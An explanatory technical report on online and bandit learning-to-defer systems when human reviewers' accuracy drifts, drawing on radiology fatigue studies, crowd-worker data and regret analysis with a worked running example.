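# Online and bandit learning of deferral when human accuracy changes

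## What does it mean to defer to a person whose accuracy changes?

In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a system decides whether a model or a person will answer each case. Most work in the field treats the person's accuracy as a constant that developers measure once, before deployment. But people tire, gain practice and change their habits, so a division of labour that works in the first week may not work in the fourth. Online and bandit methods update the estimate of the person's accuracy while the system runs. They are limited because they receive the person's answers mainly on the cases that the system passes to the person.

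Content moderation is a convenient example. A social platform receives a stream of posts, some of which break its rules. A model scores every post, immediately leaves up or takes down most of them, and sends a few to a queue for human moderators, who could not review them all. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023: 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Other fields have the same structure. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, suggest models as triage tools for chest X-rays, and Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, describe online fraud detection, where analysts have time to review perhaps 5% of purchases.

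In this report, the reviewer is the person who receives deferred cases. Many papers use the term "expert" instead, which can also mean a larger model. The deferral policy is the rule that decides whether the model or the reviewer answers a case. Kept cases are answered by the model, deferred cases go to the reviewer, and coverage is the share of cases kept.

### The loss and the optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag describe the system with two functions. The classifier h takes the features x of a case and returns an answer. The rejector r, their name for the deferral policy, returns 0 to keep the case and 1 to defer it. Write y for the correct answer and m for the reviewer's. The 0-1 deferral loss is then

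L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is simply the error rate of the combined system: a mistake counts the same whoever makes it. Consulting a person also takes time and money, so Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, add a separate term, a cost c multiplied by the share of cases deferred.

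Since the loss is an average over cases, one can work out the best policy for each case separately. Let q(x) be the model's chance of being right on a case with features x, and p(x) the reviewer's. Keeping the case has an expected loss of 1 − q(x), and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − p(x) + c. Deferring is therefore at least as good whenever

p(x) − c ≥ q(x).

Mozannar and Sontag prove the rule without the consultation penalty c and for the best possible classifier, whose q(x) is the probability of the most likely label. Soen and colleagues give the version with a penalty and a fixed model, and trace it to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. The penalty is measured in errors, so at c = 0.05, twenty consultations count as much as one error. If the model is right 80% of the time and the reviewer 90%, the rule defers as long as c is no more than 0.10.

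The rule compares the model's accuracy with the reviewer's, so the model's uncertainty alone does not determine who should decide. If the model has a 55% chance of being right on a post and the reviewer has a 50% chance, the model should decide. If the model has a 90% chance on another post and the reviewer has 99%, that post should go to the reviewer when there is no consultation cost, even though the model is fairly confident. A reviewer can also be more accurate than the best possible classifier, because the person may have information that is missing from x, such as a patient's history. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) derives the corresponding rule for several reviewers, which is to follow whoever is most likely to be right.

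In practice, developers have to estimate p(x), usually from a training set that contains the features, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer for each case. They then keep the estimate fixed. Some work assumes a value for p(x) instead. Lykouris and Weng let the number of posts and the capacity of the review team vary over time, but they assume that a reviewer who looks at a post always discovers the truth, so reviewer accuracy never changes in their model.

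### Putting a time index on the reviewer

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, replace the fixed accuracy p(x) with p(x, t), where t is the position of a case in the sequence: the t-th image of an annotation session, say, or the t-th scan of a working day. They leave everything else alone. The relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis stays the same, and so does the best classifier. The loss becomes a sum over t, and the optimal rejector becomes a function of both the case and the time. With a consultation cost, it defers when

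p(x, t) − c ≥ q(x).

Although the right-hand side hasn't changed, the same scan may be better left to the radiologist at nine in the morning and to the model at five in the afternoon. The radiologist's accuracy can also recover. Mou and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who tires over the morning and recovers for a few hours after lunch and a walk.

The best policy changes only when the reviewer's accuracy minus the deferral cost c crosses the model's accuracy. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and c is zero. If the reviewer's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, the reviewer makes three times as many mistakes, but deferring is still the better choice. If it falls from 85% to 75%, using the model's prediction becomes the better choice.

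Mou and colleagues measured the benefit of a time-dependent rejector in a simulation on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Over sequences of 50 images, the simulated reviewer's accuracy followed the curve of one of three real annotators. A system with a single deferral rule for the whole sequence reached 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% accuracy with the three annotators, while a system with a separate deferral output for each of the 50 positions reached 93.8%, 93.5% and 94.9%. The second system had learned the curve beforehand from training data that included the reviewer's answer at every position, whereas an online system has to learn it as it goes. The gain of roughly one to three and a half points is therefore the benefit of time dependence when the curve is already known.

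### Drift in the reviewer, the cases and the model

Drift here means that a reviewer's probability of being right on a given kind of case changes over time, so p(x, t) changes while x stays the same. Two other changes can look much like drift.

A person's overall accuracy can change because the cases change. Suppose a moderator is right on 95% of text posts and 75% of videos. With four text posts to every video, the moderator's overall accuracy is 91%. If the mix shifts to half and half, it falls to 85%, even though the moderator is as accurate as before on each type. The deferral policy can itself cause such a shift, because when the model handles more cases, those that still reach the person tend to be the hard ones. The cases may also change in response to the system, as when fraudsters alter their tactics to get past a detector. Leitão and colleagues distinguish these changes in the data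 from changes in the decision-makers, who learn new concepts and revise their beliefs, and they point out that standard learning-to-defer methods model neither.

The other is an update to the model. If developers retrain a model and its accuracy rises from 80% to 92%, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time becomes the worse choice instead of the better one, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Leitão and colleagues explain that developers cannot simply retrain on the records of a running deferral system as they did on the original data, because the records lack human answers for the cases the model kept, and those cases differ systematically from the deferred ones.

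A real deployment may well undergo all these changes at once. Most of the theory varies only the reviewer's accuracy and holds everything else fixed. This makes the effect of drift visible, but whoever runs the system must still tell the causes apart.

### The sequential protocol

An online system takes cases one after another and cannot go back to revise an answer. Round t runs as follows:

1. A case with features x arrives.
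2. The deferral policy keeps or defers it, using only what earlier rounds have revealed.
3. The model or the reviewer answers, and that answer stands.
4. The system incurs a loss of 1 if the answer is wrong, plus c if the reviewer gave it.
5. Some feedback arrives, and the system updates its estimates.
6. The reviewer's accuracy may change before the next case.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses a protocol of this kind with a pool of reviewers, and at the start of each round the system also receives a list of the available reviewers. The paper assumes that the whole sequence of cases, availability and costs is fixed before the algorithm makes any random choice. Reviewers' accuracy can therefore change in any way over time, but not in response to the system's decisions. This assumption fails if reviewers tire when the system sends them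 many cases.

Step 5 involves bandit problems, which are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler chooses among several machines, called arms, each with its own unknown payout, and sees a reward only from the arm he pulls. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study the version in which the payouts change over time. In deferral, the arms are the model and each particular reviewer, and bandit feedback shows only the result of the chosen action. Dang and colleagues apply this strictly. When their system answers a case itself, it receives feedback only on whether its answer was right. When it defers, it receives feedback on whether that reviewer was right and what the consultation cost. Many real systems receive somewhat more feedback, but they normally lack the reviewer's answers to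 cases the model answers itself.

A system with bandit feedback has a reason to choose an arm that currently looks worse: to find out whether it still is. This is called exploration, while choosing the arm that looks best is called exploitation. Dang and colleagues' algorithm balances the two with an exploration rate γ, which may vary from round to round. The system picks at random from all available actions with probability γ, and otherwise takes the action with the highest score.

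### Static and dynamic regret

Researchers judge an online policy by its regret, the extra loss it incurs compared with some benchmark. Write loss(t, a) for the expected loss of arm a in round t, and a(t) for the arm that the policy actually chose. Then

static regret = Σ loss(t, a(t)) − min over a of Σ loss(t, a),

dynamic regret = Σ loss(t, a(t)) − Σ min over a of loss(t, a),

with each sum running over all rounds. Static regret compares the policy with the best single arm in hindsight, and dynamic regret compares it with the best arm at every moment. The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the minimum, as Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, observe. Dynamic regret can never be the smaller of the two. The difference between them depends on how the arms' losses change over time and is the same for every policy.

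Static and dynamic regret can differ greatly. Suppose there are 10,000 cases, no consultation cost and a model that is right 80% of the time. The reviewer is right 90% of the time on the first 5,000 cases and 70% on the rest. Letting the model handle every case leads to 2,000 expected errors, and so does always deferring, with 500 in the first half and 1,500 in the second. A policy that never defers therefore has zero static regret. Deferring in the first half and using the model in the second would lead to only 1,500 expected errors, so the same policy has a dynamic regret of 500. If both halves grow equally, its dynamic regret stays at 5% of the cases while its static regret stays at zero.

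Besbes and colleagues give a two-phase example in which the action is a number x. The cost is x² in the first half of T rounds and x² − 2x in the second. The best action is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best fixed action is ½, which is wrong in every round and has a total cost T/4 higher than switching from 0 to 1. A guarantee of low static regret therefore doesn't show that a policy tracks a changing reviewer, so a reader has to check which kind of regret a theorem bounds before relying on it. Besbes and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, no policy can guarantee dynamic regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds if the total amount of change may grow in proportion to that number.

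### The running example

The example used from here on has 10,000 cases of one kind and no consultation cost. The model is right 80% of the time. The reviewer is right 90% of the time on cases 1 to 1,000, 70% on cases 1,001 to 2,000, and 90% afterwards, so the reviewer's accuracy has two changepoints. The expected errors are as follows.

| Cases | Always keep | Always defer | Switch perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
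| 1 to 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 |

The best single arm is the reviewer, with 1,200 errors. A policy that always defers has zero static regret and a dynamic regret of 100, all from the thousand cases of the dip. Perfect switching has a static regret of −100. These figures are averages, and in any one run chance would typically move each total by 30 or 40 errors. The example includes a recovery at case 2,001 because a policy that has stopped deferring by then gets no answers from the reviewer and so can't detect the recovery.

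*Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) uses a benchmark between these two extremes, one that may change arms only a limited number of times. In the running example, allowing one change doesn't reduce errors, because the best option is then to keep the first 2,000 cases and defer the rest, which again gives 1,200 errors. Allowing two changes lowers the total to 1,100.

Dang and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and the same arithmetic affects how to interpret that regret. The features of a case may include the round number, so a "fixed" strategy can still vary with time, but only in limited ways because its scores are linear in the features. If the round number is the only feature that changes, such a strategy can defer to the reviewer on only one unbroken stretch of cases, and it too stops at 1,200.

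There is also more than one way to measure how hard the example is. Besbes and colleagues, in both of their papers, add up the size of the changes from round to round. Here the reviewer's accuracy moves by 0.2 twice, for a total of 0.4. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, count how often the best arm changes, which here is twice. If the reviewer's accuracy fell only to 85% and then recovered, the total change would be 0.1, but the best arm would never change, and the right policy would be to defer every case.

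## How much does human accuracy change, and how fast?

In the running example, the reviewer's accuracy drops 20 percentage points from one case to the next and recovers a thousand cases later. Few researchers have measured a change that large. Most published changes are a few points, and two of the largest studies found almost no drop.

The speed of a change matters as much as its size, because a system can estimate accuracy only by counting right and wrong answers. Suppose a reviewer's accuracy falls from p by an amount δ, and the system compares n answers from before the fall with n answers from after it. Chance alone makes two such counts differ, with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). For the fall to be twice as large as that, the system needs about

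n = 8p(1 − p)/δ²

answers on each side. If the reviewer starts at 90%, a fall of 10 points takes about 70 answers on each side to show, and a fall of 1 point takes about 7,200. Whether a system can follow a drift by counting therefore depends on how many cases the reviewer answers before accuracy changes again.

### Within a reading session

A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection with time on a task. The first evidence came from radar operators in the Second World War, who spotted fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, looked for the same effect in English breast screening, where two readers examine every woman's mammograms in batches. For a random half of the batches, the two readers saw the cases in opposite orders. If readers grew less alert towards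 the end of a batch, the two would be most alert for different women, so they would disagree more often and together find more cancers.

In a trial covering 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres, having the two readers go through each batch in opposite orders did not significantly change how often they found cancer or how often they disagreed. They found cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same, and disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of cases respectively. The trial's design could have hidden a modest decline in accuracy, because the median batch held only 35 cases and, in 30 of the 46 centres, nothing prevented the second reader from seeing the first reader's decision.

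*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the same trial, addresses the short batches by using time stamps to join consecutive ones into sessions of up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. It counts only first readers' decisions. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, did not change over the 200 cases, which take most readers more than two hours. The recall rate, the share of women sent for further tests, fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.99% at the 40th case and 3.24% at the 200th. Nearly all the recalls that disappeared were false alarms, so specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, rose. Readers also got faster, from 74 seconds a case to 55. After a break, the recall rate climbed part of the way back. The pattern was the same whichever end of the batch readers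 started from, so case order can't explain it.

In Norway, radiologists' sensitivity fell slightly over the course of a batch. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches?* (2021). After adjustment for the hour, the weekday and the individual radiologist, sensitivity was 88.6% at the tenth case of a batch, 87.7% at the 60th and 85.9% at the 150th. Specificity rose from 94.8% at the tenth case to 95.9% at the 150th. These sensitivities count only cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, because the data excluded cancers that were found between screenings.

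The unadjusted Norwegian figures look far worse, with sensitivity falling from 93.2% for the first three cases of a batch to 83.7% for cases after the 66th. Much of that gap is probably due to case mix, since readers caught 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings among the first three cases and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or first readers had sometimes pointed out suspicious images, which the next reader then opened first, so they left the first three cases out of their adjusted estimates.

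### A moved threshold or a lost skill

Sensitivity and specificity moved in opposite directions in Norway, and signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, explains how that can happen without any loss of skill. A reader forms an impression of how suspicious an image looks and recalls the woman if the impression exceeds some threshold. Skill determines how well the impressions separate cancers from healthy tissue, and the threshold determines how much suspicion it takes to act. If the impressions follow normal distributions of equal spread, one can calculate the two separately. With z as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution,

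d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity),

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(1 − specificity)].

Here d′ measures skill and c is the threshold. When a reader becomes more reluctant to recall women, c rises and d′ stays the same, so the reader misses more cancers but raises fewer false alarms. A loss of skill lowers d′.

In the adjusted Norwegian figures, d′ is 2.83 at the tenth case and 2.82 at the 150th, while c rises from 0.21 to 0.33. By this measure, the radiologists lost almost no skill but needed more suspicion before they flagged an image. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) interpret both countries' results as a threshold shift. They suggest that the shift led the Norwegian readers to miss more cancers because they were working at a different point on the trade-off between misses and false alarms.

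A deferral system that counts all errors equally would score the Norwegian shift as an improvement. With five cancers per 1,000 women, the radiologists' overall accuracy rises by about one percentage point between the tenth case and the 150th, because they become more accurate on healthy women, who vastly outnumber those with cancer. Over the same stretch, the share of cancers missed rises from 11.4% to 14.1%. Where misses do more harm than false alarms, the system has to track the two kinds of error separately.

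### Over a working day

The most striking time-of-day figures come from workshops at Australian and New Zealand radiology conferences between 2013 and 2017. Abdulaziz Alshabibi and his colleagues analysed 197 readings of a test set of 60 mammograms, 20 of them abnormal. Specificity was 82.74% between eight and ten in the morning, 71.70% between ten and noon, 81.39% in the mid-afternoon and 73.95% in the late afternoon. The late-morning drop means four or five more false alarms among the 40 normal cases. Mou and colleagues cite this result as evidence that reviewers' accuracy drifts.

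The time-of-day difference in mammogram reading is weak evidence of lost skill. The researchers compared people who had read at different hours and did not follow anyone through a day. Diagnostic Imaging's *Reading Mammograms?* (2020) reports that they also ruled out fatigue, because a workshop session is nothing like an eight-hour shift. Sensitivity to lesions did not fall in the late morning and may have risen slightly, so they suggest that readers had become more cautious and lowered their threshold for flagging a lesion.

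An earlier experiment, *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection* (2011), found no significant difference in sensitivity, specificity or overall score when 69 experienced breast radiologists read 50 mammograms at assigned hours between 7 am and 8 pm. With so few readers spread over so many hours, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The direction of drift may also differ between people. In *Factors Causing Variability When Reading Mammograms* (Alshabibi, 2022), ten radiologists read a test set without breaks. The experienced ones improved in the last series of cases while the less experienced ones got worse, so an average over the whole group could hide both changes.

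Better evidence of lost skill comes from tests before and after work. According to the review *Fatigue in radiology*, Krupinski and colleagues asked 20 radiologists and 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) to look for fractures in 60 cases before a day of clinical practice and again after one. Their area under the curve fell from 0.885 to 0.852. This measure is the chance that a reader rates a random abnormal case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so a shift in the reader's threshold for calling a case abnormal would not have lowered it on its own.

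Hospital records also show higher error rates at night and late in long shifts. Ruutiainen and colleagues, in *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents*, examined 8,062 reports, of which 79 had major discrepancies. The odds of a major discrepancy nearly doubled in the last two hours of a 12-hour overnight shift. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study of 10,090 body CT scans in which 32 radiology fellows made errors in 2% of daytime readings and 3% of night readings. These are large relative increases, but each lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

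Records like these can also reflect which patients come at which hour. Radiology Business' *'Hungry judge effect'* reports that the average suspicion score varied with the time of day in over 35,000 prostate MRI readings by 26 radiologists. Average scores alone aren't enough to tell whether the radiologists changed their thresholds or the clinic saw different patients in the morning.

### Over a working week

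Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist's week using a curve from a 2021 study by Jan Vosshenrich and colleagues, which compared 117,402 preliminary reports by residents with senior staff's corrected versions. The study measured how similar the two texts were, with 1 meaning that the senior radiologist changed nothing. On Fridays, average similarity fell from 0.85 at 8 a.m. to 0.69 at 5 p.m. The average for all of Friday was 0.79, compared with 0.84 to 0.86 on other days. Similarity recovered somewhat after lunch.

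Because this pattern is regular, a system can pool many Fridays to learn it even if a single Friday holds too few cases. But as Mou and colleagues point out, an edit does not necessarily mean a wrong diagnosis, and supervisors may edit more thoroughly at some hours than at others. When Mou and colleagues rescaled the curve to the range of accuracies measured for three radiologists on chest X-rays, the drift was too small to change any deferral decision during the week, so they amplified it for their experiment.

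### Over months of practice

Learning is even slower. *Quantifying Radiology Residents' Learning Curves in Report Writing Performance Through Report Comparison* (Vosshenrich, Guntli and colleagues, 2024) applied the same text comparison to 246,984 reports written between September 2017 and November 2022. Similarity to the final report rose by about 6% from first-year to fifth-year residents, according to Radiology Business' *Scientists devise automated, 'big data' approach to assess radiology residents' report writing progress*. The curve describes skill in writing reports, which may improve faster or slower than diagnosis. The records span just over five years, so the curve must also rest largely on comparisons between different people.

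Simple labelling work shows no comparable trend. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for three to nine months. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for describing images, from 88.4% to 87.5% for writing questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking other workers' answers. A worker's average accuracy over the first five tasks predicted their accuracy in the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points. A fixed estimate of accuracy would do nearly as well as an adaptive one for such a workforce.

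These workers could stop whenever they liked, unlike a moderator or radiologist on shift. Some of the stability may come from which workers stayed. In a separate experiment with 1,134 workers, Hata and colleagues found that people whose work fell below a strict acceptance threshold tended to leave, while the rest kept working at their usual quality.

### The few who decline sharply

Average accuracy can stay stable while some individuals become much less accurate. Mou and colleagues looked for such individuals in CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 online annotators each labelled 200 small photographs, with ten attention checks mixed in. They split each session into two halves of 100 photographs and found 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points from the first half to the second. Nine of the 18 had passed the attention checks. Harder images did not explain the drop, because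 other annotators stayed accurate on the same photographs.

Nine annotators out of 2,571 is about one in 300, and a search through thousands of records for large falls will find some that are due to chance. An annotator with a constant accuracy of 95% would show such a fall less than once in a thousand sessions, but one with a constant accuracy of 85% would show one about once in fifty. Counting the annotators who improved by more than 10 points would help show how many of the nine falls are due to chance. Some of the falls are clearly real, though. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 dropped to about 15% for a short stretch and recovered. The CIFAR-10 simulation described earlier used the accuracy curves of these two annotators and one other, so its gains apply to a rare kind of reviewer.

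The table gives the size of each change and the number of cases over which it occurred. The last column shows the result of the formula from the start of this section for a single reviewer.

| Setting | Change | Cases over which it occurred | Answers needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo labelling, 18 of 2,571 annotators (Mou and colleagues) | accuracy down more than 10 points | 100 in each half | about 40 |
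| Workshop mammograms, early against late morning (Diagnostic Imaging) | specificity down 11 points | separate sessions of 60, different readers | about 95 normal cases |
| Norwegian screening (Backmann and colleagues) | sensitivity down 2.7 points | 140 | about 1,100 cancers, or 220,000 women |
| English screening (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues) | recall rate down 1.4 points, sensitivity unchanged | 200 | about 1,800 |
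| Image descriptions (Hata and colleagues) | accuracy down 1.3 points | about 3,100 for the median long-term worker | about 1,000 |

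## What can the system observe, and when does it stop learning about the reviewer?

The system receives the reviewer's answers only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring, it gets no further direct evidence about the reviewer. What it can learn from each answer depends on the feedback the deployment provides, and even a 10-point fall in the reviewer's accuracy takes dozens of answers to detect.

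### Three kinds of feedback

| Feedback | After a kept case, the system sees | After a deferred case, the system sees | Deployments that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of the chosen action only | whether the model was right | whether the reviewer was right | help desks where customers report only whether the answer worked |
| Outcome always, reviewer's answer only on request | the outcome, and so whether the model was right | the outcome, and so whether the model and the reviewer were right | forecasts of weather or demand |
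| Correct label only from a person | nothing | the person's answer, which counts as correct | content moderation, question answering, security alerts |

Dang and colleagues use the first kind, bandit feedback. If there are ten possible labels and the model's answer is wrong, this feedback doesn't reveal which of the other nine is right. With two labels, learning whether an answer was right also reveals the correct label, so the first two rows of the table give the same information. When a reviewer's correct answer reveals the label, the system can also check what the model would have answered, because running the model takes very little compute. It can't check what a reviewer would have answered on a kept case, because no reviewer has looked at it.

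In forecasting, the outcome becomes known whatever the system does. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that always observes the outcome but sees an outside forecaster's prediction only if it requests one. Before deployment, the system can also learn from an archive containing every available forecaster's prediction at each date. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of feedback and states the underlying assumption that requesting an answer does not change the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for weather forecasting but fails for a bank that blocks a suspicious purchase, since the bank may never find out whether the purchase was fraudulent.

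Sometimes only a person can supply the correct label. In online selective classification, the system either answers a case or abstains, and it sees the label if and only if it abstains. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of ordering more medical tests instead of offering a diagnosis and of sending a security alert to a human. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by customer support. Its system stores every answer from a human expert but never learns whether its own guesses were right. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, posts that the system doesn't send for review also never get a human label. In that model and in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which studies language models backed by overloaded human experts, the label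 arrives only once the review is finished.

These models assume the reviewer is always correct, setting p(x, t) to 1, so a system built on them cannot measure the reviewer's errors. It can count how often the model and the reviewer disagree, but it treats every disagreement as the model's error.

One wrong answer from a reviewer can then cause lasting errors. The most cautious algorithm of Réveillard and colleagues represents each question as a point in space and assumes that questions with the same correct answer form one convex region. It answers a new question itself only if the question lies between earlier ones to which the reviewer gave the same answer. Otherwise it defers to the reviewer. If the reviewer is always right, the algorithm never makes a mistake. But suppose questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct answer is A below 0.5 and B above it. The reviewer has answered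 A at 0.05 and 0.25, and B at 0.6 and 0.9. The algorithm defers a new question at 0.3, and the reviewer, who is tired, answers B. The algorithm now treats everything from 0.3 to 0.9 as B, so it will answer every later question between 0.3 and 0.5 incorrectly and never defer any of them.

Gangrade and colleagues describe work by Cortes and others with the opposite feedback, where the system sees the label only when it answers. When it abstains, it leaves the decision to a user who never reports back, so it can learn how good its own answers are but nothing about the user's.

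### How a greedy policy stops learning

Incomplete learning means settling on a worse choice because the evidence that would correct it no longer arrives. A greedy policy, which always takes the action that currently looks best, is enough to cause this. The policy defers while p̂, its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, is at least q, the model's accuracy. Once p̂ drops below q, the policy stops deferring and receives no more answers from the reviewer, so p̂ stays the same and the policy never defers again.

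In the running example, the reviewer's accuracy drops from 90% to 70% on cases 1,001 to 2,000, while the model's stays at 80%. Suppose a greedy policy knows the model's accuracy and estimates the reviewer's from the latest 100 answers. For the first thousand cases, the estimate stays near 90% and the policy defers every case to the reviewer. From case 1,001 on, answers with 70% accuracy replace answers with 90% accuracy, so the estimate falls by about 0.2 percentage points per case. It reaches 80% after about 50 cases, and the policy switches to the model.

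Up to this point, the policy has made only about 5 more errors than perfect switching would have, because it took 50 cases to react. But when the reviewer recovers at case 2,001, the policy sees no new answers that could raise its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy. It keeps the last 8,000 cases and handles them with an accuracy of 0.80, when the reviewer's would have been 0.90, so it makes 800 extra errors.

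| Cases | Greedy | Always defer | Switch perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 205 | 300 | 200 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Total | 1,905 | 1,200 | 1,100 |

The greedy policy adapts to the reviewer's accuracy, yet it makes 705 more errors than a policy that defers every case. Always deferring is the best single arm here, so this difference is also the greedy policy's static regret. With 100,000 cases instead of 10,000, the missed recovery alone would add 9,800 errors. A guarantee that static regret grows more slowly than the number of cases would therefore rule out this failure, but it wouldn't ensure that a policy avoids the dip.

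A policy that reacts more slowly is less certain to fail, but it still can. If the policy averages all the reviewer's answers since the first case, its estimate falls to 80% only around case 2,000, just as the reviewer recovers. In roughly half the runs, chance pushes the estimate below 80%, and the policy stops deferring permanently and makes about 2,000 errors in total. In the other half, it keeps deferring and makes about 1,200.

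This can happen even if the reviewer's accuracy never changes. Suppose the reviewer has a constant accuracy of 90% and the policy averages all answers from the first one. A single mistake among the first four answers brings the estimate down to 75% or less, and the policy never consults the reviewer again. The chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A long initial trial makes early bad luck less likely to matter, but it doesn't help with a later dip.

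A reviewer can also look bad because the system hasn't yet learned how to use their answers. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues consider a forecaster who follows daily changes in temperature well but always predicts too high. The forecasts are worth requesting once the system has learned to subtract the bias. Until then they produce large errors, so the system may stop requesting them before it has learned the correction. The paper's algorithm therefore adds a bonus for forecasters whose corrected predictions might still turn out to be good.

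### Why a fall is visible and a recovery is not

When a reviewer's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the system can detect the drop from the cases they are answering, and the loss stops growing once it reacts. If the system then stops deferring, it can't observe a recovery, however long it waits, and the loss from missing one grows with every further case. The same applies to a new reviewer who starts below the model's accuracy and improves through work elsewhere. A reviewer who no longer receives cases may also lose practice, which the system wouldn't observe either.

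Mou and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own method, writing that "a system that rarely defers cannot notice when the expert recovers". Their recurrent network processes the cases in order and carries information forward. One of its inputs is whether the reviewer's last observed answer was right. That input doesn't change while the system keeps cases, so if the reviewer's last answer before a long run of kept cases was wrong, the network receives that mistake as the latest observation for the whole run.

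In the photograph experiment, withholding all feedback on the reviewer's answers lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. The loss was small because the network had learned the reviewer's usual accuracy curve in training. Feedback mattered more when the simulated reviewer had a temporary drop in accuracy that was absent from training. For one annotator whose accuracy dropped by 15 points, feedback raised the system's accuracy by 0.58 points. A system that has learned that radiologists recover after lunch can start deferring to them again at two o'clock without new evidence, but this doesn't help when a reviewer recovers at an unexpected time.

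When the system stops deferring one kind of case to a reviewer, it can sometimes use other evidence to estimate how the reviewer would do on those cases. If it still defers other kinds of cases to the same reviewer, an improvement on those suggests an improvement on the cases it now keeps. Other reviewers' performance can also provide evidence. The forecasting model of Montreuil, Yu and colleagues learns from the archive how forecasters' predictions move together, then uses each forecast it obtains to update its estimates of the others. Within one regime of the model, meaning a stretch of time that follows one fixed set of equations, obtaining a forecast reduces the variance of the estimate of another forecaster's prediction by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of zero removes none.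 Evidence from other reviewers can therefore help detect changes that affect everyone, such as an unusual season, but not one radiologist's bad night, which is unrelated to how colleagues are doing. To detect that, the system has to audit the radiologist by deferring some cases it would otherwise keep.

### Accuracy on deferred cases

Even while the system is deferring, the reviewer's record covers only the deferred cases, which are often the hard ones. Suppose there are two types of case and each consultation with the reviewer counts as 0.05 errors.

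| Type of case | Share of cases | Model is right | Reviewer is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 95% | 98% | keep |
| Hard | 20% | 60% | 75% | defer |
| All | 100% | 88% | 93.4% | |

The best policy keeps the easy cases, because the reviewer's 3-point advantage doesn't cover the consultation cost, and defers the hard ones. In its records, the model is then right 95% of the time and the reviewer 75%. These figures make the model look far better, although the reviewer is more accurate on both types of case. If the developers therefore stop deferring, the 2,000 hard cases in every 10,000 produce 800 errors instead of 500. Fewer consultations save the equivalent of 100 errors, so the net loss is 200.

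The reviewer's recorded accuracy falls further if the model improves and takes over some of the hard cases. Suppose the reviewer is right on 85% of one half of the hard cases and 65% of the other. Once the model handles the first half, the reviewer's recorded accuracy falls from 75% to 65%, and a system that wrongly attributes the drop to fatigue will defer even less.

Possible remedies are to estimate accuracy separately for each type of case or to reweight the deferred cases to resemble the whole stream. Reweighting gives each deferred case a weight of 1/π(x), where π(x) is the probability that the policy defers a case with features x. If the policy never defers easy cases, π(x) is 0 for them and there are no answers to reweight. This is one reason Dang and colleagues need an exploration rate above zero when the system sees only the result of the chosen action. The random choices give every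 available reviewer a known chance of receiving any case.

### Selective labels and apple tasting

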